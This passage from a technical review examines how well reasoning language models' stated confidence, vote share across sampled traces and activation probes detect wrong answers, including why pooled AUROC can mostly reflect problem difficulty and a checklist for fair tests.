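On average, 91.7% of the numeric ratings were 95 or higher, with a range of 72.4% to 96.8% across the models. Two models never gave a rating below 50. All seven failed Cacioli's validity screen, which splits ratings at 50 and rejects a model's ratings if more than 95% fall on one side or if nearly all wrong answers get a high rating. The screen would also reject ratings that varied usefully between 60 and 100, but these ratings varied too little for that to explain the result.

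The AUROCs were still above chance, between 0.53 and 0.68. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 95 to every right answer and to 90% of the wrong ones, and a lower rating to the remaining 10%. Its AUROC is 0.10 + 0.90/2 = 0.55, because ties count as half. A user could reject the low-rated answers but couldn't use the ratings to find the other wrong ones.

The study used trivia, one numeric prompt and compressed versions of the models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models on mathematics in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They sampled ten responses per problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and confidence clustered at the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones.

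Training a model only to get answers right can make this worse. When Finlay and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model this way, the AUROC of its stated confidence on mathematics fell from 0.64 to 0.50. Its accuracy was 79% and its calibration error was 0.21, which together imply that it stated almost 100% confidence in nearly every answer.

Training can also reduce the problem. The usual method adds a reward that falls as the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome grows. CALIBER uses two such rewards, and cut the 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 0.21 to 0.03 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.81. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that a reward of this kind lowered calibration error in Qwen3-8B without improving AUROC, because the model rarely gave a low rating and so rarely got feedback on one. They therefore fine-tune the model first on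 examples that cover the whole confidence scale.

### Confidence and commitment

Even ratings that vary may not be estimates of correctness. Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tested whether they predict what the model does next better than they predict whether its answer is right. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and had to either commit to it, which would send it to a fictitious user, or abstain by replying "I don't know". It had no information about this second task when it gave the rating.

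Kumaran then computed two AUROCs for the same ratings, one for predicting whether the model would commit or abstain and one for predicting whether the answer was right. The reasoning models were Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B in its thinking mode. The four test sets included 500 MMLU-Pro questions in science and mathematics, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that the models had to answer without options. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test set, the ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness. The median difference in AUROC was 0.16, compared with 0.13 for four models without long reasoning.

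This difference doesn't by itself show that the ratings measure something other than correctness. Suppose a model's ratings are well calibrated, and it abstains whenever the rating is below 60. The ratings then predict abstention perfectly but correctness only imperfectly, because three in ten answers rated 70 will be wrong.

In models without long reasoning, Kumaran found that the probability a model assigned to its chosen option predicted correctness better than its verbal confidence rating did. Kumaran then subtracted the part of each rating that this probability could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, which is about chance. The ratings in these models therefore contain a component that relates to whether the model commits to an answer, but apparently not to whether the answer is correct.

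The same test is much weaker for reasoning models. Their option probabilities carried almost no information about either outcome, so subtracting them removes very little. These models also had the same trace in context when they rated the answer and when they decided whether to commit, so hedged wording in the trace could have both lowered the rating and prompted the abstention. The difference in prediction is well established for reasoning models, but the evidence for the explanation comes mainly from the other models.

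Activations in Gemma 4 31B, with thinking turned off, provide further evidence. A linear probe on the activations just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain. A probe trained on correctness at the same position reached only about 0.66, and the two probes' directions were almost unrelated. The questions were factual, so the correctness figure may not hold for mathematics.

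Stated confidence still helps somewhat to detect errors. Across Kumaran's combinations of model, test set and prompt, its AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.51 to 0.77. The reasoning models also abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones on every test set. But a rating of 95% from an untrained model mostly indicates that the model would keep its answer, not that the answer has a 95% chance of being right.

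### Whether longer reasoning inflates confidence

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue that longer reasoning might raise a model's confidence in wrong answers. They suppose that the model settles on a hypothesis early and that each further step is more likely to support the hypothesis than to contradict it. The reasoning then looks more and more consistent, and the stated confidence rises even if the hypothesis is wrong.

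Their experiment gives little support for this. They used 47 questions designed to trap the model, each repeated with three random seeds, and four prompts that asked for anything from a direct answer to a full solution with checks. Only Llama-3.1-8B, which isn't a reasoning model, was tested with all four prompts. A larger Llama model was tested only without reasoning.

The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46% at the shortest setting to 74% at the longest. The reported figures imply that its average confidence rose from about 95% to 98%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 49 to about 25 points. Some errors persisted, such as a wrong answer to a logic question that the model gave with a confidence of 1 both without reasoning and with a short chain of thought.

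The paper's main evidence is that calibration error rose with brief reasoning and fell again with longer reasoning, but those figures can't be right as reported. Calibration error averages the gaps within groups of answers, so it can never be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy. Yet the paper reports an overall gap of 0.49 and a calibration error of 0.044 for answers given without reasoning. The sample is also selective, since only 574 of the 1,368 calls produced a usable response to a trap question, and a model may be less likely to give a clear number when it is uncertain.

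Cacioli found the opposite relationship in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Over 409 trivia questions, longer traces went with lower confidence, with a rank correlation of −0.41, or −0.36 after controlling for question difficulty. Hiremath and Hiremath changed the length of the reasoning on the same questions, while Cacioli compared traces of whatever length the model wrote. The model may write more when its confidence is low, so Cacioli's correlation doesn't show how making it write more would affect its confidence. A proper test would give reasoning models different token limits on the same mathematics problems and track confidence separately for right and wrong answers.

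### Closed models on GPQA and MMLU-Pro

When a commercial model returns only text, users need to know whether its stated confidence adds anything to the other signals in that text. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompting both to reason step by step without seeing the answer options. They sampled four traces per question and asked for a rating of each from 0 to 100.

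They compared the ratings with a geometric score. To compute it, they cut each trace into overlapping 30-word windows and turned each window into a vector with a separate embedding model. The score depends on how much closer the next-to-last window is to one answer option than to the others. The last column of the table shows how much AUROC rose when they added stated confidence to this score.

| Test set | Model | AUROC of stated confidence | Gain over the geometric score alone |
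|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | +0.055 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | +0.006 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | +0.016 |
| MMLU-Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | +0.112 |

Stated confidence added the most for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MMLU-Pro and almost nothing for the same model on GPQA-Diamond, where its ratings also varied most from one request to the next. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 on its own but added only 0.002, presumably because it repeated information already in the geometric score. The MMLU-Pro sample had only 200 questions, and the paper's table gives the gains without confidence intervals.

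The evaluation may also understate how well the models judge their own answers. The paper counts an answer as right if the option closest to the trace is correct, but the model rated its own answer, and the matching can select a different option. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, the paper reports 51% accuracy alongside these results, but 70% elsewhere for a vote over four traces.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the fixed options with candidate answers from another language model and added Llama 3.3 70B as a third model under test. Stated confidence contributed statistically significantly in only 6 of 18 combinations of test set, model and source of candidates. This test was harsher than any user would face, because stated confidence had to improve on signals that included whether the correct answer was among the candidates, which a judge model could determine only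 with the correct answer. When added to the geometric score alone, stated confidence raised the median AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69.

Stated confidence was better than the vote share at identifying questions where none of the sampled traces had proposed the right answer. On GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the vote share separated these questions from ones the vote got right with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.58, which is indistinguishable from chance. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.67.

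## Checking that a score reflects the trace and not the difficulty of the problem

A score that reflects only how hard a problem is can have a high pooled AUROC and still be useless for choosing among traces of the same problem. Probe scores, vote shares and stated confidence can all reflect difficulty in this way.

### How a constant score reaches an AUROC of 0.90

A two-question example from Zhou and colleagues shows how a score can predict correctness by tracking only the difficulty of the problem. The model gets nine of ten traces right on an easy problem, where every trace gets a score of 1, and one of ten right on a hard problem, where every trace gets a score of 0.

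The ten right and ten wrong traces form 100 right-wrong pairs. A correctly ordered pair earns one point and a tied pair half a point.

| Right trace from | Wrong trace from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

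The total is 90 points out of 100, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. The 18 pairs that share a problem are all ties, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5. Nearly all the points come from comparing a right answer to the easy problem with a wrong answer to the hard one, which a user choosing among traces for the same problem never does.

### Splitting AUROC into two parts

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut expresses this as an equation:

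$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both traces come from the same problem. The first AUROC on the right-hand side is computed over those pairs, and the second over the rest. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.18, the within-problem AUROC is 0.5, and the between-problem AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988, which gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

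On a real test set, $\lambda$ is much smaller. Suppose there are $Q$ problems with the same number of traces each, $p_q$ is the share of right traces on problem $q$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of these shares. Counting the pairs gives

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{Q}\cdot\frac{\text{average of } p_q(1-p_q)}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}$$

The second fraction is never more than 1, so $\lambda$ is at most $1/Q$. This limit is 3.3% for the 30 problems of one AIME and 0.5% for the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Sampling more traces per problem doesn't raise it. With one trace per problem, as in David's experiment on early forecasts, $\lambda$ is zero, and the pooled AUROC contains no comparison between traces of the same problem.

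A pooled AUROC can therefore rank two methods in the wrong order. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01. A score with an AUROC of 0.70 both within and between problems has a pooled AUROC of 0.70. A score with 0.50 within problems and 0.90 between them has a pooled AUROC of about 0.90, although it is no better than chance at choosing among traces for the same problem. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) calls this a well-known failure of AUROC on mixed data and relates it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within each group.

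### How much of a pooled result comes from within problems

Zhou and colleagues measured both parts for five reasoning models on two years of AIME and on GPQA-Diamond. Their scores are not probes, because they use token probabilities rather than activations. A model computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts these numbers into probabilities. The main score, the logit gap, is the difference between the logits of the most probable and the twentieth most probable next token, averaged over the trace.

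Averaged over the 15 combinations of model and test set, 99.05% of right-wrong pairs came from different questions. The table shows the AUROC of the logit gap for each model, averaged over the three test sets, with every pair weighted equally.

| Model | Same question | Different questions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
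| Gemma 4-26B | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |

The pooled figure of 0.799 depends very little on how well the logit gap ranks traces of the same question. It would have been about 0.803 if the logit gap had ranked every pair of such traces correctly, and about 0.793 if it had ranked every pair wrongly.

The researchers tested four such scores, giving 60 combinations of model, test set and score. In all 60, the AUROC was higher when comparing traces from different questions than when comparing traces from the same question. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 47 of them.

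Some of this gap comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which are the easiest to tell apart. To check how much, Zhou and colleagues averaged the logit gap over all traces of each question and compared pairs of questions with different success rates. The question with the higher success rate had the higher average in 74.0% of pairs. When they kept only questions with both right and wrong traces, about two thirds of the total, the figure fell to 66.6%. The within-question AUROC on those questions, weighting questions equally, was 0.615, and the confidence interval for the difference between these last two figures included zero. A test set with many questions that the model always or never gets right will therefore make a difficulty score look especially good.

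The 99.05% depends only on which traces were right, so it applies to any score tested on the same traces, including a probe's. The 0.583 applies only to the logit gap. A probe trained on correctness could do better within questions, as the scorer that He and colleagues trained on the last stage of reasoning did. On factual questions, Xi and colleagues' probe also did better within questions than stated confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.60 on one model and 0.54 on the other.

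### What difficulty alone can predict

Bulut measured how high an AUROC a score can reach without using the trace itself. Using 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 traces for 91,573 mathematics problems, Bulut scored each trace by the share of the other traces for the same problem that were right. For 92% of the problems there was only one other trace, so the score was whether that trace was right. This score had an AUROC of 0.873. On 64 GPQA-Diamond questions, each with 256 samples from Llama-3.3-70B, the same method reached 0.917.

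These figures are in the range of published probe results, such as those of Yuan and colleagues. Computing Bulut's score requires the answer key, so a user couldn't apply it in practice. It is meant to show how much of a high AUROC difficulty could account for. Finding out whether a particular probe relies on difficulty requires testing that probe.

The score also doesn't work as a baseline within a question. If three of eight traces are right, each right trace has two right traces among the other seven, and each wrong trace has three. Every wrong trace therefore scores higher than every right one, and the arithmetic alone makes the within-question AUROC 0. A probe's within-question AUROC should be compared with 0.5 instead.

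When there is only one trace per problem, a researcher can instead check whether adding information from the trace improves a prediction made from the question alone. Bulut did this with two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 MATH problems, and fixed the analysis before looking at the 17 test problems. The question-only baseline used MATH's difficulty level, the topic, five counts from the problem text (such as its length and the number of numbers in it), and which model was answering. Bulut then added 15 summaries of the trace's first 512 tokens, covering token probabilities and how the last layer's vector changed from one token to the next.

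The baseline predicted whether the model would succeed with an AUROC of 0.83, and adding the summaries raised this to 0.85. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was −0.05 to +0.17. The second outcome was whether the model could usually solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens. Adding the summaries lowered the AUROC for this outcome from 0.875 to 0.785, but the confidence interval for the change also included zero.

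This experiment had only 33 test traces, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The 15 summaries also leave out most of what the activations contain, so a trained probe might have found more. Bulut notes that a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt would have been a stronger question-only baseline.

Bulut's larger experiment gives a tighter limit. After four tokens, the upper confidence limit for the probe's average within-question AUROC was 0.527. The probe trained on activations with each problem's average subtracted reached 0.556 at its best cut. When Bulut shuffled the right and wrong labels within each problem, the averages at the four cuts tested ranged from 0.47 to 0.54, so 0.556 is just above what chance produced.

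These experiments tested trained probes on at most the first 512 tokens of a trace. Zhang and colleagues used probes that read completed intermediate answers. Bulut predicts that a question-only baseline and a within-question test would also substantially shrink their results, but did not check this.

### A correctness probe on 144,000 traces

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues applied some of these controls to a probe on finished traces. They sampled 144,000 traces on 35,854 hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models in thinking mode, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Nearly every problem had four traces per model. The probe was a small transformer that read activations from two layers at each step of a trace. They trained it to predict whether the final answer was right, and its AUROC on held-out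 problems was 0.81 for both models.

They then removed the part of the score predictable from trace length, the problem's rated difficulty and source, the answer's length, and whether the answer was a number. The AUROC fell to 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger one. These variables therefore accounted for a little over a quarter of the probe's advantage over chance.

The remaining 0.72 or 0.73 is pooled across questions. A published difficulty rating only approximates how hard a problem is for a particular model, so the adjusted scores may still reflect difficulty. Computing AUROC within each question on the same traces would test this directly.

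Subhnil and colleagues also trained a classifier on 11 features of the trace's text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The researchers had decided beforehand to credit the activations only if the probe beat this classifier by at least 0.05, but the margin was about 0.04. Adding the probe's score to the text features still raised the classifier's AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04, so the probe detects something those 11 features miss.

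### Which failures the probe misses

A wrong trace may come from a problem the model can't solve, or it may have nearly succeeded. To tell these cases apart, Subhnil and colleagues measured rollout rates at many points in the wrong traces, usually with 8 continuations per point and sometimes with 16. They treated a trace as recoverable at a given point if more than a tenth of the continuations from that point, or from some later point, succeeded.

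The table shows how often the probe missed each kind of failure. A failure counts as missed if the probe gave the finished trace a score of 0.5 or higher.

| Kind of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable from the start | 72% | 80% |
| Recoverable until one step, then unrecoverable | 71% | 81% |
| Recoverable at every point tested | 49% | 47% |

These miss rates are high partly because of the threshold. About 80% of the smaller model's traces and 83% of the larger model's were right, and when right answers are that common, a calibrated probe scores most traces above 0.5. A higher threshold would catch more failures but also reject more right answers.

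A probe that detects only difficulty should do best on problems the model almost never solves, but this one missed those failures more often than the ones that were recoverable throughout. Faulty grading could explain a little of this, because if the grader always marks the right answer wrong, the model will seem unable to solve the problem. Correcting the grading errors that the researchers identified lowered the probe's miss rate on this group only from 80% to 78% for the larger model. Another possible reason is that a model finishes its trace in much the same way whether it has settled on a right or a wrong answer.

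The order of the last two rows also depends on how the probe was trained. The researchers trained a second probe on the same activations, using the rollout rates as labels for wrong traces. For the larger model, the original probe scored a trace ruined by one step higher than a recoverable trace 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the second probe. The probes also differed in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

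### Finding the step where a trace fails

A problem's difficulty is the same at every step of a trace, so it can't help a probe find the step that made the trace unrecoverable. Length can still help, because these steps tend to come late. Their median position was 70% of the way through the trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a rule, fitted on other problems, that always picks the point the same fraction of the way through a trace.

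On 2,289 held-out traces from the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the failing step 46.9% of the time. A probe trained to find that step averaged 46.3% under the better of two training settings, and it didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the larger model, a different probe got 43% and the rule got 50%. Averaging five probes was the only method that beat the rule, by 2.6 points, and only under one of the two settings.

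Two problems with the data could have made the probes perform worse. Because of an alignment error, each step's activations often came from too early in the text, and in about half the traces the activations for the last step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy, because the researchers estimated them from only a few continuations. A probe with better data might still find the failing step, but these experiments give no reason to use one instead of the length rule.

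### When difficulty is useful information

Whether a score reflects the trace or the difficulty of the problem matters little to someone deciding whether to trust a single answer. If the model usually gets a problem wrong, that is a good reason to doubt its answer.

In the two-problem example, whether the score helps depends on the decision the user has to make. A user who accepts only answers with a score of 1 keeps ten of the twenty traces, and nine of them are right, so accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. A user who must return one answer to each problem can't use the score to choose, because all ten traces of a problem have the same score. Picking one at random is right 90% of the time on the easy problem and 10% of the time on the hard one, so average accuracy stays at 50%.

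Estimates of difficulty can also guide how much computation to spend. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained linear probes on a model's activations before it writes anything, and used the predictions to route each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. They found that the probes reflected how hard a question was for the particular model, which differed systematically from how hard people judged it to be.

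Zhou and colleagues used the logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many traces to sample. They kept sampling until 32 traces had passed a threshold or they had drawn 256. Compared with a majority vote over 256 traces, this used 82% fewer tokens and lowered average accuracy from 78.7% to 78.4%. Much of the saving comes from sampling fewer traces. A fixed vote over about 45 traces would use roughly as many tokens, so it would be a fairer comparison for judging whether the score helps.

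Bulut accepts that difficulty signals are useful for routing, but also lists choosing among traces of the same problem as a use for them. A pure difficulty score can't do this, because by Bulut's own equation it gives all those traces the same score.

A user who relies on difficulty should still check that the new problems vary in difficulty, since the score may stop working if they are all about equally hard. The user should also check whether a simpler method gives the same information. In Kirin's logic experiment, token probabilities and features of the question together predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.683 for the activations alone. Combining them with the activations raised the AUROC by only about 0.05.

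The objection is much more serious for claims that a model knows whether its own reasoning is right. A high pooled AUROC is not evidence for such a claim, since the probe may detect only that the problem is hard. Even a good within-question result may not be enough. On 73 pairs of right and wrong traces that shared a question, Kirin's probe found a real difference between the attempts, with an AUROC of 0.74 after 48 tokens. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens also found a difference, ranking 75% of the pairs correctly.

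### A checklist for a fair test

- Sample several traces per problem, and include enough problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.
- Put all traces of a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data. When Subhnil and colleagues split by trace instead, 97.6% of the validation traces shared a problem with a training trace. The AUROC rose by less than 0.01, but for the smaller model the adjusted difference between the miss rates for one-step failures and recoverable ones more than doubled, from 3.7 to 8.5 points.
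- Report the within-question AUROC beside the pooled one, and state how it weights the problems. For the logit gap, Zhou and colleagues got 0.615 when every question counted equally and 0.583 when every pair did.
- Compare the score with trace length, with a prediction from the question alone, and with a classifier that reads the trace's text. If possible, give the question-only prediction the activations at the end of the prompt.
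- Compute confidence intervals by resampling whole problems with all their traces, because traces of the same problem are not independent. For the early probe that Bulut tested, the interval for the pooled AUROC ran from 0.74 to 0.92, because its 1,024 traces came from only 128 problems.

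## Detecting a wrong answer: probe, vote share and stated confidence compared

The cleanest way to compare how well the three signals detect wrong answers would be to compute all of them on the same traces from a reasoning model. Althoubi came close in the study of voting and concentrated errors, recording the output of a last-token probe, the agreement among eight traces, a self-verification score, token probabilities and trace length for every trace. But the data include no stated confidence in numerical form, and Althoubi does not report AUROC for the probe or self-verification on each test set. The other studies compare the signals in pairs or use models without long reasoning.

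No signal is best in every comparison. For a user who sees only text, the evidence best supports sampling at least two traces and combining the vote share with the stated confidence. A user who has the activations and thousands of labelled answers to similar problems can expect a probe to outperform the model's own yes/no judgement, but the most detailed evidence for this comes from models that don't reason at length.

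### Vote share, length and the probe on the same traces

The table shows AUROCs from Althoubi's study for its four reasoning models. Two are Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, and two are Olmo-3-Think models from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Score and test set | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Olmo-3-Think-7B | Olmo-3-Think-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share, MATH-500 | 0.918 | 0.939 | not reported | not reported |
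| Vote share, GPQA-Diamond | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.745 | 0.800 |
| Vote share, MMLU-Pro | 0.723 | 0.771 | 0.842 | 0.837 |
| Trace length, MATH-500 | 0.868 | 0.865 | 0.897 | 0.857 |

On MATH-500, vote share across eight sampled traces ranks answers very well. Trace length does nearly as well with only one trace, because shorter traces are more often right. On the other four test sets pooled, vote share had an AUROC of 0.805 for Qwen3-8B and 0.830 for Qwen3-32B. The reported drops for length imply AUROCs of about 0.74 and 0.75, so vote share was better by roughly 0.05 to 0.08.

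Length probably works because harder problems produce longer traces. Across all eight models, its AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Some other signals mostly reflect length. Counting hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but this fell to 0.474 when Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) reports that filtering its traces by token confidence was also, in large part, filtering by length.

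The evidence on the probe is indirect. Althoubi combined six signals into one score by putting them on a common scale and fitting a weight for each on MATH-500. In all eight models, vote share got the largest weight and the probe the second largest, which suggests that the probe carries some information that vote share lacks. In the reasoning models, the weights were 0.83 to 1.15 for vote share and 0.49 to 0.78 for the probe. Althoubi quotes only one AUROC for the probe, 0.466, which is below chance, and doesn't name the model or test set in that passage.

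On the four test sets not used for fitting, the combined score was no better on average than vote share alone, with a mean difference in AUROC of −0.0003. Compared with vote share alone, the combined score's AUROC was 0.014 to 0.030 higher for three of the four reasoning models, but 0.017 lower for the fourth and lower for all four models without reasoning. With so few models and no confidence intervals, this is only weak evidence that adding other signals to vote share can help more for reasoning models than for models without reasoning.

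### How much guessing limits a score

The lower AUROCs on GPQA-Diamond are partly due to guessing. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and no score based on its output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi derives a ceiling from this. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy and $c$ the chance that a guess is right. If the model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options, it knows a share $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$ of the answers, and the highest possible AUROC is

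$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

The first term is the share of right answers that the model knew, which an ideal score would rank above every wrong answer. The second term covers lucky guesses, which no score can separate from wrong answers better than chance. Qwen3-8B got 62.9% of its usable GPQA-Diamond answers right, so $K$ is about 0.51 and the ceiling is 0.90. Its vote share reached 0.742, so guessing explains less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

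An AUROC can exceed this ceiling, because real models don't simply know or guess. Suppose a model always gets a third of the questions right, always gets another third wrong, and gets each of the rest right half the time. Its accuracy is 50%, so the formula gives a ceiling of 0.83, but a score equal to its true success rate on each question would have an AUROC of 0.94. The formula is still a useful warning against comparing AUROCs between multiple-choice and open-ended tests.

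### Token probabilities that change direction

The relationship between correctness and the probability a model assigns to the tokens of its final answer can reverse when reasoning is turned on. In Althoubi's combined score for Qwen3-8B, the answer's log-probability had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes, at −0.080 with reasoning off and −0.379 with it on, so Althoubi claims a reversal only for the smaller model.

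This may be because the log-probability mostly measures how firmly the chain of thought has already settled on an answer, and firmer commitment may be a bad sign among wrong answers.

These weights don't establish the abstract's claim that the log-probability predicts error with reasoning on. A weight in a combined score measures what a signal adds to the others, so a signal that predicts correctness by itself can still get a negative weight if it overlaps with vote share. The weights also come from a single fit per model, without confidence intervals. An AUROC for the log-probability alone, in each mode, would show whether it predicts correctness or error.

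There is more direct evidence of instability for the entropy of the answer tokens, a related signal that is low when the model concentrates its probability on few candidates. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, low entropy predicted correct answers on AIME (AUROC 0.803) but wrong answers on MATH-500 (AUROC 0.389). *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar reversal between the Qwen3 and R1-Distill model families for all its measures based on absolute confidence or entropy. A user therefore has to check even whether a high score predicts right or wrong answers, using labelled answers from the same model and kind of problem.

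### Stated confidence and vote share with more traces

Del and colleagues made the most useful comparison for users without access to activations. They tested GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Each model wrote ten traces per question, each up to 60,000 tokens long. They then repeatedly drew one, two, five or eight of the ten traces and measured how well each score predicted whether the majority answer was right.

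For stated confidence, they averaged the ratings of the traces that gave the winning answer. The combined score is

$$s = \lambda \cdot \text{vote share} + (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{average stated confidence}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.5. If two traces agree and their average rating is 0.90, the combined score is 0.95. If they disagree and the chosen trace has a rating of 0.97, the score is only 0.735.

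The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models. A single trace always has a vote share of 1, so vote share and the combination need at least two traces.

| Test set | Score | 1 trace | 2 traces | 5 traces | 8 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.849 |
| | Vote share | – | 0.661 | 0.741 | 0.776 |
| | Combined | – | 0.855 | 0.879 | 0.887 |
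| GSM8K | Stated confidence | 0.687 | 0.719 | 0.759 | 0.775 |
| | Vote share | – | 0.633 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| | Combined | – | 0.777 | 0.808 | 0.824 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Stated confidence | 0.664 | 0.672 | 0.788 | 0.817 |
| | Vote share | – | 0.826 | 0.859 | 0.900 |
| | Combined | – | 0.895 | 0.919 | 0.941 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Stated confidence | 0.746 | 0.768 | 0.802 | 0.808 |
| | Vote share | – | 0.663 | 0.733 | 0.754 |
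| | Combined | – | 0.803 | 0.816 | 0.821 |

On every test set except AIME, stated confidence beat vote share at the same number of traces. On GPQA-Diamond, one rating from one trace (0.746) was almost as good as the vote share of eight (0.754), and on MMLU-Pro mathematics the single rating was slightly better. The GPQA-Diamond result may not carry over to other models. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues used a different set-up and got much lower figures for two commercial models.

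Combining vote share and stated confidence helped on all four test sets. Averaged over the three mathematics sets, the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.842 with two traces, while eight traces gave 0.814 for stated confidence and 0.794 for vote share. Del and colleagues conclude that adding a second trace and combining the scores helps more than further sampling for either signal alone. This holds for their averages, but on AIME and GPQA-Diamond a single signal with eight traces did slightly better than the combined score with a quarter as many. On AIME, vote share reached 0.900 and the combined score 0.895. On GPQA-Diamond, stated confidence reached 0.808 and the combined score 0.803.

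The combination works partly because it breaks ties. With two traces, the vote share can only be 0.5 or 1, so many answers get the same score. Stated confidence can then rank the tied answers. This may also explain why the researchers found that the choice of $\lambda$ hardly mattered. If stated confidence differs by at most 0.1 between questions, any $\lambda$ above one sixth ranks two-trace answers in the same order, first by vote share and then by stated confidence.

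The two signals also overlapped less in mathematics than in other subjects, and less with few traces than with many. Combining them helped most in those conditions.

### The exception on AIME

Vote share's lead on AIME comes from two of the three models. With eight traces, its AUROC was 0.924 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.880 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 0.793 and 0.706 for stated confidence. For the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, stated confidence did better at every number of traces, with an AUROC of 0.952 at eight traces compared with 0.897 for vote share.

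Stated confidence may have performed worse because of how the models were asked for it. Del and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged the models to reflect on how certain they were. In a separate test of six prompts, that one averaged an AUROC of 0.694 in mathematics, while a plain request for an answer and a confidence reached 0.732. They also report that a simpler prompt substantially improved stated confidence on AIME. Adding a second pass that checked the reasoning before rating it took more computation but reached only 0.738 in mathematics, barely better than the plain request.

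The AIME figures are also less certain than the reported error ranges suggest, because those ranges account for the variation from sampling different traces but not from choosing a different set of 60 problems.

### Whether longer reasoning weakens the vote share

Del and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-20B at its low reasoning setting and compared the two settings at equal token budgets. In mathematics, physics and psychology, vote share was much worse at detecting errors with long reasoning, while stated confidence remained strong. Longer traces allow fewer votes within the same budget, which could explain some of this difference.

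Althoubi used eight traces both with and without reasoning. Switching reasoning off raised the vote share's AUROC on MATH-500 from 0.918 to 0.952 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.939 to 0.956 for Qwen3-32B. On the other test sets pooled, it rose from 0.805 to 0.869 for the 8B model and from 0.830 to 0.893 for the 32B model. This fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers agree more often, which makes them harder to tell from right answers by vote share.

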